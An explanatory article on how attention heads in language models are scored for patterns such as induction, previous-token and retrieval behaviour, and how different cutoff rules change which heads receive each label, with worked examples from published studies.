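# How the choice of cutoff changes which attention heads count as matching a pattern

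## What does it mean to say that an attention head matches a pattern?

Most large language models are transformers, networks that read a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at every position. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, sort these heads into types such as previous-token heads, induction heads and copying heads. They usually score each head on how closely its behaviour fits a pattern, then give the type's name to every head that scores above some cutoff. The cutoff is mostly a matter of convention, and changing it changes which heads get the name.

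### The matrix of weights

In a text of T tokens, an attention head at position i assigns a weight a(i, j) to each position j up to and including i, and these weights sum to one. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's position gets a large share of this weight. The weights form a T-by-T matrix with one row for each position i. Entries above the diagonal are zero because the head can't use tokens that come after position i. The head combines information from the positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the residual stream, a running vector at position i that later layers take as input.

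An attention head has separate sets of parameters for determining where its attention weights go and what it writes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper on which most later work builds, calls these the QK (query-key) and OV (output-value) circuits. A head can therefore put its attention weight in the right place and still write nothing useful. The previous-token and induction scores depend only on the attention weights, while the copying score depends on the output.

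One way to find a pattern is to plot a head's attention matrix as a heatmap and look at it. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), a previous-token head appears as a reliable line just below the main diagonal, and an induction head appears as short diagonal streaks wherever a phrase recurs. The caption for the one previous-token head found this way describes it only as "(primarily)" of that type. Another way is to choose which cells of the matrix the pattern should fill and score the head by the average attention weight in those cells.

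### The previous-token score

For the previous-token pattern the cells are those one step below the diagonal:

P = (1/(T−1)) Σ a(i, i−1), summed over i = 2 … T

The average leaves out position 1 because no token precedes it. A head that always puts all its weight on the preceding token scores 1. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the small language model GPT-2 predicts which name completes a sentence, computes this average on sequences of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues compute it on text from the model's training data, so even the simplest score has two versions.

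### The induction score

The induction pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If B followed A earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "D" in the text, an induction head attends to the first "urs".

This takes two heads, since the token "urs" carries no record of what came before it. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues analysed, a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head, in a later layer, then gives high weight to positions where that preceding token matches the current one. Models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads. GPT-2 seems to use a second method as well, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the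 current token and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the position right after it. The induction score doesn't distinguish between these methods because it depends only on where the weight goes. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* accordingly separates behavioural definitions of these heads from mechanistic ones.

To compute the score, researchers draw N random tokens, write the sequence out twice and run the model on all 2N tokens. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a preprint on how models recall items in order, give the formula:

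I = (1/(N−1)) Σ a(i, i−N+1), summed over i = N+1 … 2N−1

For a token at position i in the second copy, the target is position i−N+1, which comes right after the same token's position in the first copy. The sum leaves out the final position, 2N, because its target would fall in the second copy.

Here is an invented head on the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, so that N = 5:

| Position | Current token | Target | Weight on the target |
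|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B, at position 2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | B | C, at position 3 | 0.8 |
| 8 | C | D, at position 4 | 0.1 |
| 9 | D | E, at position 5 | 0.7 |

The weights add up to 2.5, and dividing by 4 gives a score of 0.625. This head attends strongly to its target in three rows and weakly in the fourth, but a head with a weight of 0.625 in every row would get the same score.

A head with no preference among positions would attend uniformly, so position i would give each position it can reach a weight of 1/i. With N = 50, the weight on the target would fall from 1/51 at the start of the second copy to 1/99 near its end, for an induction score of about 0.014. A head that scores 0.2 on the same sequence puts about fourteen times as much weight on the target as uniform attention would, but still puts four fifths of its weight elsewhere. Whether it "matches" the induction pattern depends on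 whether matching means attending to the target much more than uniform attention would or putting most of its weight there.

### Why random tokens

In ordinary text, a head could attend to the right token for the wrong reason. "Potter" is a plausible word after "Harry" whether or not it has already followed "Harry" in the passage, and Olsson and colleagues worry about simple copying heads that attend to any earlier token that might fit next. Random sequences remove these cues about which token is plausible. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) add in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that nothing in the first copy is predictable, so a model that predicts the second copy well must be using the first. Random sequences are also practical because the experimenter knows every target in advance.

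The first copy is uninformative for the score, but the head must still attend to something there because each row of attention weights sums to one. Ji-An and colleagues found that the head with the highest induction score in GPT-2 small attends mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token during the first copy, then shifts to the induction targets when the repetition starts. Olsson and colleagues put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of their test sequences. They note that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores.

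A drawback of testing on random tokens is that models rarely see such text in training. A high induction score is direct evidence of what a head does on repeated random tokens, but only indirect evidence of its role in a normal paragraph.

### One name, several formulas

The calculation behind an "induction score", also called a "prefix-matching score", varies between papers. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), a preprint, repeats 50 tokens four times and averages over the 150 tokens in the later copies. With four copies, a token near the end has three earlier occurrences and so three targets, and the weights on them can be either added or averaged. The speech preprint adds them. Olsson and colleagues describe an average over all the relevant entries, but presumably they added the weights too, because they report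 a head at 0.94. A plain average couldn't exceed about 0.5, since each row's total weight of one is split among its targets.

A bigger discrepancy is over which token the head should attend to. Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching confusingly. The literal meaning of their definition is that the head attends to tokens "that were followed by" the current one, and only the next sentence makes clear that they mean the token induction would predict. They corrected the definition once, in September 2022. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) cites their paper for a score that measures attention from the second A back to the first A, a different pattern that the preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists separately as duplicate-token attention. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the earlier A and none to B scores 0.9 by one formula and 0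 by the other. The preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also measures attention to the earlier A, but acknowledges that this is the duplicate-token pattern and tests the usual target as well. The two targets give the same classification for 86.9% of heads, so about 13% change their label with no change in any cutoff.

The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, uses another variant, the share of all the head's attention that falls on the expected cells. It multiplies the attention matrix cell by cell with an ideal pattern of ones and zeros, sums the products and divides by the total attention. That total includes the rows of the first copy, where there is nothing to match. For the invented head above, the module divides the same 2.5 by ten rows instead of four, which lowers the score from 0.625 to 0.25, or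 to slightly above that if the tenth row also has weight on its target.

### The copying score

Attending to B is of little use unless the head also makes B more likely as the next token. A model's final step produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw number that it converts into a probability, and a copying score measures how far the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In the recipe of Olsson and colleagues, one runs the model on 25 random tokens, takes the head's contribution to the residual stream and converts it straight into logits, skipping all the layers in between. One then subtracts the mean logit and sets the negative values to zero, so that only increases count. The next step is a ratio:

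R = (increase for the attended token) / (increase for all tokens in the sample)

Olsson and colleagues give the range of R as 0, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 0.5, for a head that raises only the attended one, and stretch it to run from −1 to 1. If the stretching is linear, the copying score is

C = 4R − 1

A plain share would go up to 1, not 0.5, so the paper's description leaves the exact denominator unclear. If R ranges from 0 to 0.5, a copying score of zero corresponds to R = 0.25. Zero is then only the midpoint of the scale, not a natural border between copying and not copying.

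Because the calculation skips the later layers, it can score a head too low if those layers still have to process the head's output. Olsson and colleagues suspect this happens with a head that helps with translation. *Interpretability in the Wild* measures copying differently, by taking the dot product of the head's output with the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of B. The result has no fixed upper limit.

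### Two properties, and no number

Olsson and colleagues say they first used "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Their 2022 paper defines the term by two properties a head shows on a repeated random sequence. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

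Each condition excludes some heads that meet the other. Many heads copy without prefix matching. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, and they exclude these. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a preprint from September 2026, still uses both conditions. It sets a threshold on each score and finds that seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pass both.

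How high do the scores have to be? Olsson and colleagues never give a number. They write in a footnote that heads don't show the two properties perfectly and that "our measurements give us a continuum", though with a clear subset of heads far above chance. They plot how the scores are distributed, and in their ablation charts they colour heads as "previous token", "induction" or "other" without stating the rule behind the colours. The nearest thing to a cutoff is the exclusion of heads with negative copying scores. Their worked examples suggest how much room that leaves:

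| Head, by what it does in text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

They call all of these induction heads. Any cutoff on copying above 0.20 would take the name away from the translation head.

Later definitions are no more exact. Ji-An and colleagues say an induction head should have a "large" matching score and a positive copying score, and Saanum (2025) describes it as a head that "typically attends" to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The scores also don't always separate a clear subset of heads. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and they note that most heads across their models have similar scores. These results don't strictly contradict the count of seven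 heads in the same model, because that count also depends on copying. But such similar scores would be surprising if only a few heads specialise in induction, and the implementations may differ in ways that aren't visible in the formulas.

Computing the scores doesn't require a cutoff. TransformerLens returns one number per head and leaves the user to decide which heads to label. A label is a yes-or-no statement based on a continuous score, so someone has to choose a rule for assigning it, whether a fixed value, a rank or a multiple of chance. Bajaj and colleagues use rank. They switch off the highest-scoring heads, anywhere from 1 to 300 of them, and call all the heads they switch off "induction heads". The invented head that scored 0.625 is an induction head with a cutoff of 0.5 but not with a cutoff of 0.7, even though the weights in its matrix are the same in both cases.

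## Which rules turn a score into a label?

Researchers turn scores into labels using a fixed value, a multiple of a baseline, a percentile, a rank or a decision by hand. These rules can give different labels for the same scores, as one published list shows. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 128 sequences, each of 100 random tokens written twice. The table gives the ten highest induction scores and the type they eventually assigned to each head. L5H1 means head 1 in layer 5, counting both from zero.

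| Head | Induction score | Assigned type |
|---|---|---|
| L5H1 | 0.936 | Induction |
| L5H5 | 0.927 | Induction |
| L6H9 | 0.925 | Induction |
| L7H10 | 0.914 | Induction |
| L7H2 | 0.849 | Induction |
| L10H1 | 0.474 | Backup name mover |
| L9H9 | 0.458 | Name mover |
| L9H6 | 0.437 | Name mover |
| L5H0 | 0.425 | Induction |
| L10H7 | 0.367 | Negative name mover |

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes name movers, attention heads that copy the correct name to the end of a sentence. Backup name movers do this copying when researchers remove the name movers, and negative name movers counteract it.

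Five of these heads count as induction heads under a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The top 5% of the 144 heads would be about seven, and a top-ten rule gives ten. Uniform attention would score about 0.007 on these sequences, so a cutoff of 50 times that is about 0.35. All ten heads pass it, and others further down the list may too. Yamagiwa and colleagues label six by hand.

### A fixed score

A fixed cutoff defines the label without determining how many heads receive it. With a cutoff of 0.5, every induction head puts more than half its attention on the target on average, and a model may have forty such heads or none. The label's meaning still depends on the scoring formula, since the invented head that scored 0.625 would fail the 0.5 cutoff if scored with TransformerLens's head detector. Olsson and colleagues also use a fixed cutoff, at zero, when they exclude negative copying scores.

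A fixed cutoff is easy to defend when the scores jump. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives an example, though with layers rather than heads. It looks for the layer at which a model retrieves the answer to a multiple-choice question. The experiment swaps the letters of two options, so that the right answer moves from D to B, for example, and then overwrites the residual stream at one layer with its value from the original run. The score is 0 if this has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original answer. The paper sets the boundary at the last layer where the median score stays below 0.1, and reports that any cutoff between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same layer in each of three models. The range is that wide because the median sits near zero and then climbs above 0.66 within two layers.

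The induction scores in the table have a similar jump, so any cutoff between 0.474 and 0.849 labels the same five heads. But for previous-token scores in the same model, Yamagiwa and colleagues list one head at 0.988 and nine more from 0.533 to 0.330, with no gap larger than 0.07 among those nine. A cutoff between 0.330 and 0.533 would separate heads with nearly equal scores.

### A multiple of a baseline

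*Spectral Probe-Circuits*, an unreviewed preprint from May 2026 by a single author, Yongzhong Xu, states its cutoffs as multiples. Xu divides a head's attention to the target position by a baseline for other positions and calls the result selectivity. The induction test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each has a random pair A B somewhere in the filler and a second A at the end, and Xu classifies heads by where they attend from that last position. The preprint covers seven models:

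| Model | Heads | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| TS-51M | 128 | Simple stories with a planted recall task |
| GPT-2 124M | 144 | FineWeb |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | The Pile |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | The Pile |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | The Pile |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | DCLM |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | DCLM |

FineWeb, the Pile and DCLM are large collections of text. TS-51M is Xu's own model, which Xu trained six times from different random starting points. It is too small for the induction test, so Xu has it recall a code word instead. GPT-2 124M has the same layout as GPT-2 small but was trained differently, so heads with the same number in the two models don't correspond to each other. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

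Xu measures each head's selectivity for six patterns: induction, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token, and nearby tokens two to five places back. The default cutoffs depend on what the label is for.

| Use | Cutoff | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a head a type | 30× | Not stated |
| Membership of the induction circuit | 50× | An ablation experiment on Pythia 410M |
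| Membership of the previous-token circuit | 100× | Selectivities for this pattern run much higher |
| Choosing heads for further tests | 2× | Keeps every head at 10× or more and drops most of the rest |

A circuit here is the set of heads that Xu ablates together to test whether they carry out a task. With these defaults, a head whose strongest pattern is induction, at 40×, is an induction head by type but isn't in the induction circuit.

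Like a fixed score, a multiple doesn't fix how many heads qualify. Its advantage is that it compares the score with the attention a head gives other positions, which matters because a weight of 0.1 is unremarkable in a text of ten tokens and large in a text of a thousand. But Xu found previous-token selectivities in the millions, and so set the higher cutoff for that pattern. A multiple of 50 is therefore a stricter standard for one pattern than for another.

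### A percentile or a rank

A percentile or top-k rule fixes the number of labeled heads regardless of their scores. The top 5% is about 51 heads in a model with 1,024 heads, 19 in Pythia 410M, and six in Pythia 1B, which is larger but has only a third as many heads. The rule would label the same share of heads in an untrained network, or in a one-layer model, where induction heads can't form. The score of the last head included does vary, so a list of "the top 20 induction heads" is hard to interpret without the score of the twentieth.

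Ranks do have an advantage over fixed cutoffs because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. TransformerLens's head detector lowers all induction scores by nearly the same factor, so the top ten heads would hardly change, while a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude many more.

*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), a preprint on language models that transcribe speech, uses a plain top-k rule. It averages each head's prefix-matching score over 40 random sequences and, citing earlier papers, calls the k highest-scoring heads induction heads. It then blocks these heads from attending to the speech input and measures how many more words the model gets wrong. As a control, it blocks k random heads from the same layers. A set number of heads suits this design because the two groups have to be the same size.

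The choice of k also decides which heads can serve as controls. The head ranked k+1 can be drawn as a control even if its score is almost identical to that of the head ranked k, and a control group with several such heads would make the induction heads look less important than they are. Bajaj and colleagues guard against this by excluding the 300 highest-scoring heads from their random controls even when they ablate far fewer, so the heads in between belong to neither group.

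Fixing the number of labelled heads in advance can also affect claims about where heads sit. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a preprint, classifies a language model's 192 heads using four attention scores and reports five induction heads, all in layer 12. It suggests that they share a layer because the model is designed so that all the heads in a layer draw on one compressed representation, which makes it efficient for induction heads to be together. A rule that labelled the top 5% of heads would give nine or ten induction heads in the same model, and these would all sit in one layer only if the extra four or five were also in layer 12.

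### Labelling by hand

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a measure of how closely two heads are related, based on the overlap between the directions that their weights read from and write to. They needed labels to check this measure against heads known to work together, so they started from the types in *Interpretability in the Wild*. When they recomputed the scores, they found that GPT-2 small has many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. So they took the top ten heads for each of the two larger types and gave the type's name to each of those heads that didn't already have another label.

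All ten candidates for the previous-token label received it because none had a conflicting label, although L4H11 puts 99% of its attention on the preceding token and L3H6 only 33%. *Interpretability in the Wild* had given this label to three of the ten.

Whether a head is labeled an induction head depends on the label it already had. Four of the top ten heads were already labeled as some type of name mover, and they kept those labels. Three of those four have higher induction scores than L5H0, which was labeled an induction head. No cutoff on the induction score could produce this set, since L10H1 is excluded at 0.474 and L5H0 is included at 0.425. L5H8 and L5H9, which the earlier study had called induction heads, weren't in the top ten and lost the label.

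Yamagiwa and colleagues labeled only the top three heads as duplicate-token heads, because the scores drop steeply after that. Those three score 0.703, 0.660 and 0.133, and the next head scores 0.045. The lowest labeled score is therefore 0.133 for duplicate-token heads, 0.330 for previous-token heads and 0.425 for induction heads, all in the same model and on the same sequences.

The head with 0.133 is L0H1. Apart from induction, it also shows that a single score can miss part of what a head does. On average it gives 0.918 of its attention to the current token, which makes it one of the clearest examples in GPT-2 small of a head that attends to its own position. Yamagiwa and colleagues also give it the second-highest "identity" score, but their annotation labels it a duplicate-token head.

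Judging by hand lets researchers use information that no score contains, such as what a head is known to do in real sentences. But nobody can apply the same rule to another model and expect a comparable count. In a model that no one had studied, there would be no earlier labels to consider, and all ten heads in the induction list would presumably be called induction heads.

### Passing two tests

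An induction head is supposed to copy as well as match, so a rule can require a head to pass on both scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples that strengthen a given head, offers some evidence that the copying score adds information. Its method got worse at picking out the examples that promote induction when it measured only prefix matching instead of the whole head. The paper concludes that a head's attention pattern doesn't capture everything that makes it an induction head.

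*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) computes both a prefix-matching score and each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token. Because the two are highly correlated, it reports only prefix matching in its main text. Whether one score can replace the other depends on how well they agree about the highest-scoring heads, and a high correlation across all heads doesn't guarantee that agreement.

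*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives a rough check. It labels a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an induction head if the head exceeds the 95th percentile of both scores. For copying, it compares the head's effect on the logit of the right token with its effect on 512 random tokens that don't occur in the sequence, so a head doesn't score highly just because its output is large. Of the model's 1,024 heads, the number that can pass on either score is

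0.05 × 1,024 ≈ 51

That is also the most that could pass on both, and it would happen only if the two scores picked out the same heads. If the scores were independent, the number passing both would be about

0.05 × 0.05 × 1,024 ≈ 2.6

In the preprint's model, requiring heads to pass on copying as well as prefix matching cuts the count from 51 to seven. Seven is nearly three times the number expected if the two scores were independent, but some overlap is to be expected because a head can hardly copy the right token without attending to it. The effect may be different for the models in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, which also measures the contribution to the logit in another way.

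Each percentile cutoff fixes how many heads pass its own test, but anywhere from zero to 51 heads could pass both. That seven do depends partly on the model and partly on the choice of the 95th percentile. The preprint tests its cutoff for layers but reports no similar test for this one.

The label was meant to rule out the possibility that the ten "opinion heads", which carry a user's stated opinion to the point where the model answers, are just induction heads copying a letter from the prompt. None of the ten passes both tests. This alone is weak evidence, because with only seven induction heads among 1,024, ten heads picked at random would include none of them about 93% of the time. Stronger evidence is that all ten opinion heads have copying scores near zero, which is true wherever the cutoff lies.

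The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* applies a looser version of the rule to GPT-2 small, requiring a head to be in the top 10% on both scores. At most 14 heads could qualify, and about 1.4 would be expected to if the scores were independent. The post names four that do: L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9. *Interpretability in the Wild* classifies L5H5 and L6H9 as induction heads, but L9H6 and L9H9 as name movers. In the sentences that paper studies, name movers use information that the induction heads pass to them through another group of heads. The rule therefore gives the same label to heads at two different stages of one process.

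According to the post, a head that does something complicated in ordinary text may fall back on induction when random tokens leave it nothing else useful to do. It would then pass both tests. Adding a second score doesn't help, because both scores come from the same artificial sequences. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the two name movers with induction scores of 0.458 and 0.437 and leave them labeled as name movers. The two heads count as induction heads under the top-10% rule but not under a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

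### The strongest label or every match

When researchers look for several patterns at once, they must also decide whether a head can match more than one. Xu uses two rules. The first labels each head only with the pattern it is most selective for, and only if that selectivity is at least 30×. The second checks every head for a single pattern and counts all those above the cutoff, regardless of which other patterns they match.

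L11H14 in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for induction. Labelling each head by its highest selectivity makes this one a first-token head and excludes it from the count of induction heads, but it easily passes a 50× cutoff for induction. Its induction behaviour seems to matter, since Xu reports that ablating this head alone halves performance on the induction test, though the model gets only 3.7% of the items right to begin with.

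Heads like this are common in larger models because many heads in those models use the first token as an attention sink. Xu recommends screening for one pattern at a time when at least 70% of a model's heads have first-token as their strongest label, and names Pythia 410M and the three 1B-class models as cases. But Xu reports a share of 54% for Pythia 1B, and a later passage leaves that model off the list. The choice between the two labelling rules therefore also involves a cutoff, which the preprint applies inconsistently.

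In Pythia 410M, Xu finds one induction head when labeling each of 80 preselected heads by its strongest pattern. Xu finds 11 when screening all 384 heads for induction at 50×, even though 50× is the stricter cutoff.

The labelling rule is only part of the reason, because the preselection also removes heads. To choose the 80, Xu collects each head's output at the final position of every test sequence and measures how many directions these outputs spread over. The measure is the participation ratio,

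PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i (strictly, the squared singular value of the matrix of outputs, divided by the sum of all of them). A head that writes the same thing whatever the text has a PR of about 1, and a head whose output depends on the content has a higher one. Xu adds up the excess over 1 across the whole of training and ranks the heads by the total. Nothing in this ranking refers to induction, so an induction head can come low in it.

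Xu's figures for the 30 highest-ranked heads separate the effect of preselecting heads from the effect of keeping only each head's strongest label. Only three of the 11 heads from the full screen are among the 30, so preselection removes eight. Only one head in the 30 has induction as its strongest label. All three remaining heads are well above 30× for induction, so at least two of them must have a stronger pattern as their label. Extending the list from 30 heads to 80 may bring back some of the eight, but the count of induction heads stays at one. Of the 80, 25 are labelled as previous-token heads, 20 as first-token heads and 18 as attending mainly to the current token, while 15 don't reach 30× for any pattern.

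In GPT-2 124M, where only 20% of heads have first-token as their strongest label, the two approaches nearly agree. The strongest-label rule finds five induction heads among 30 preselected heads, and the screen of all 144 heads finds five or six (the preprint reports both counts). The larger model has a fifth as many induction heads as GPT-2 124M by the strongest-label rule, but about twice as many by the full screen.

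Strongest labels are convenient for describing a whole model, because each head counts once and the counts for each type add up to the total. But they depend on which patterns are on the list. If Xu had left out first-token attention, L11H14 would be labeled an induction head. Using strongest labels also assumes that selectivities for different patterns are comparable, and Xu's separate cutoff for previous-token heads suggests they aren't. A head that matches two patterns will tend to get the label of whichever pattern produces larger selectivities.

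Screening for one pattern at a time avoids both problems, but a head can then belong to several groups. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some heads are in both the induction circuit and the previous-token circuit, so adding the two circuits' sizes would count those heads twice.

Xu's defaults mix the two approaches. A head needs only 50× for induction to join the induction circuit, but to join the previous-token circuit it needs 100× for the previous token, and previous-token must also be its strongest label. L11H14 scores 124× for induction and 287× for the first token, so it joins the induction circuit even though induction isn't its strongest label. If its 124× were for the previous token instead, it would clear the 100× cutoff but still be left out of the previous-token circuit.

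## How much does the number of matching heads change when the cutoff moves?

Moving a cutoff adds or removes exactly the heads whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. The count curve keeps track of this for every possible cutoff. If s(h) is the score of head h, then

N(t) = the number of heads h with s(h) > t

When t is below every score, N(t) is the total number of heads. It falls by one each time t passes a head's score, and reaches zero at the highest score. A small increase in the cutoff, from t to t + d, therefore removes

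N(t) − N(t + d) ≈ f(t) × d

heads, where f(t) is the number of heads per unit of score around t. If no head scores near t, the cutoff can move a little without changing anything. If many do, even a small move changes the count.

In the induction scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues list for GPT-2 small, no head scores between 0.474 and 0.849, so any cutoff between those values gives five matching heads. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 adds four heads, for a total of nine.

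A top-k rule fixes the count and uses the same curve to find the cutoff. A fixed cutoff can move within the gap in scores without changing the count, but the same gap makes the choice of k matter more. In GPT-2 small, going from the top five heads to the top six adds a head with little more than half the score of the fifth. Going from nine to ten lowers the cutoff only from 0.425 to 0.367.

### Xu's counts at several cutoffs

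*Spectral Probe-Circuits* counts induction heads at more than one cutoff for four of its models. The scores are selectivities. A dash means the preprint gives no count.

| Model | Heads in total | 100× | 50× | 30× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 8 | 11 | – | – |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | – | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – |

In Pythia 1B, the count doubles when the cutoff drops from 50× to 30×, then nearly doubles again by 10×. In OLMoE, it stays at four between 50× and 30× because no head has a selectivity in that range. Xu writes that any cutoff from 30× to 100× picks out the same four OLMoE heads, but a chart caption in the preprint gives three heads at 100×. If the caption is right, the fourth head's selectivity is between 50× and 100×, and the count stays at four over a narrower range than Xu states.

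The count also stops being flat once the cutoff is low enough. Xu estimates a noise floor for each model from the attention that heads pay to randomly chosen positions, and this floor is below 2× in every model. The shares of heads above the floor work out to 70 heads in OLMoE, 33 in Pythia 1B, 71 in Pythia 410M and 12 in OLMo 1B. Lowering the cutoff from 30× to the noise floor therefore raises OLMoE's count of induction heads from four to 70. Xu doesn't report where in that range most of the increase happens.

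A count curve can't rise as the cutoff increases, so we can also use it to check published figures. Xu reports that a cutoff of 2× leaves 21–38% of heads for further tests. But in OLMo 1B, only 4.7% of heads have an induction selectivity above a floor that is lower than 2×, so at most 4.7% can be above 2×, and the 21–38% range can't describe induction in that model. The range presumably counts heads that pass for any of the six patterns, though the preprint doesn't say so.

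### Which model has more?

At 50×, Pythia 1B has fewer induction heads than OLMoE, three against four. At 30× it has more, six against four. The order changes because OLMoE's four heads are all fairly selective, while Pythia 1B has several weaker ones that the stricter cutoff excludes. Pythia 1B has half as many heads in total, so a larger share of its heads are induction heads at both cutoffs: 2.3% against 1.6% at 50×, and 4.7% against 1.6% at 30×.

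The cutoff also determines whether Pythia 410M or GPT-2 124M has more induction heads. At 50×, Pythia 410M has 11, about twice as many as GPT-2 124M. At 300×, Pythia 410M would have none, because its most selective induction head is at 203×, while GPT-2 124M would have at least one, at 681×.

The same happens with previous-token heads:

| Model | 50× | 100× |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 13 | 8 |
| OLMo 1B | 11 | 9 |
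| OLMoE 1B-7B | 12 | 8 |

OLMo 1B has the fewest matching heads at 50× and the most at 100×. The differences come entirely from heads near the cutoff. The two strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 1B have selectivities of about 98 million and 1.1 million and would pass any plausible cutoff. Five others have selectivities between 50× and 100×, so the count drops from 13 to eight when the cutoff rises from 50× to 100×.

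The choice of cutoff can also change comparisons between types of head. Xu describes the previous-token circuit as two to four times the size of the induction circuit, but counts previous-token heads at a cutoff of 100× and induction heads at 50×. With these cutoffs, the ratios are 2.7 for Pythia 1B, 3.0 for OLMo 1B and 2.0 for OLMoE. With 50× for both types, they rise to 4.3, 3.7 and 3.0. Previous-token heads outnumber induction heads in all three models either way. There may be good reasons to use different cutoffs, since previous-token selectivities are much higher.

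### How much two sets overlap

When two sets of heads come from the same scores, the stricter set lies entirely inside the looser one. Their Jaccard overlap is then just the smaller count divided by the larger:

J = N(strict cutoff) / N(loose cutoff)

For Pythia 1B at 50× and 10×, the overlap is 3/11, or about 0.27. Two researchers running the same test on this model, one using each cutoff, would agree on three heads and disagree on eight. At 50× and 30×, the overlap is 0.5. For Pythia 410M at 100× and 50×, it is 8/11, or about 0.73.

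For comparison, Xu screened GPT-2 124M at 50× after training it on FineWeb, and again after further training on OpenWebText. The same five heads passed both times, an overlap of 1.00. The further training therefore changed the set of matching heads less than changing the cutoff does in Pythia 1B. However, both datasets are English web text, the second stage of training was short, and the overlap was measured only at 50×. The selectivities of the five heads also stayed roughly constant, so the overlap probably isn't just an accident of where the cutoff was set.

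Requiring a head to pass on two scores can make the count more sensitive to the cutoffs. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, seven heads pass both 95th-percentile cutoffs. Lowering both cutoffs to the 90th percentile would double the number of heads that pass on each score. If the scores were independent, the expected number passing both would quadruple. They aren't independent, so the actual count could grow by more or less than that, but it couldn't fall.

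### Retrieval heads and the long tail

Published scores for retrieval heads cover much more of the count curve than Xu's four cutoffs do. The term comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), in which Wu, Wang and colleagues hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying it. For each needle token the model produces, a head gets credit if its highest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it gets credit for, so a head credited for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

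This score already contains a yes-or-no rule. A head that gives 0.40 of its attention to the right token gets full credit if every other token gets less, but no credit if another token gets 0.41. The final score averages about 600 tests, covering three needles, 20 text lengths and ten positions within the text.

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if it scores above 0.1, which means that it copies at least a tenth of the requested tokens on average. They tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, all now several generations old, and found the following ranges:

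| Retrieval score | Share of a model's heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% |
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 25–52% |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% |

In a model with 1,024 heads, a cutoff of 0.1 would give between 31 and 61 retrieval heads, while counting every head that scores above zero would give roughly 280 to 560. No positive cutoff includes heads that score zero, so lowering the cutoff from 0.1 can add only heads that score between zero and 0.1. That group is several times larger than the group above 0.1.

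The paper isn't entirely consistent about the cutoff. The main text says that 3–6% of heads score above 0.1, while a chart caption says that less than 5% score above 0.5. Both can be true, but "less than 5%" would then be a very loose bound, and later measurements suggest that it is.

Those measurements come from *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to reduce made-up answers by comparing a model's predictions with those of a copy whose retrieval heads are switched off. To decide how many heads to switch off, Gema, Jin and colleagues ranked the heads of five models by retrieval score and published the scores at rank 1 and at every tenth rank from 10 to 100. The top head scores above 0.9 in the three Llama 3 models, 0.87 in Mistral-7B and 0.77 in Qwen2-7B. The scores fall to between 0.32 and 0.47 by rank 10, and to below 0.1 in all five models by rank 50.

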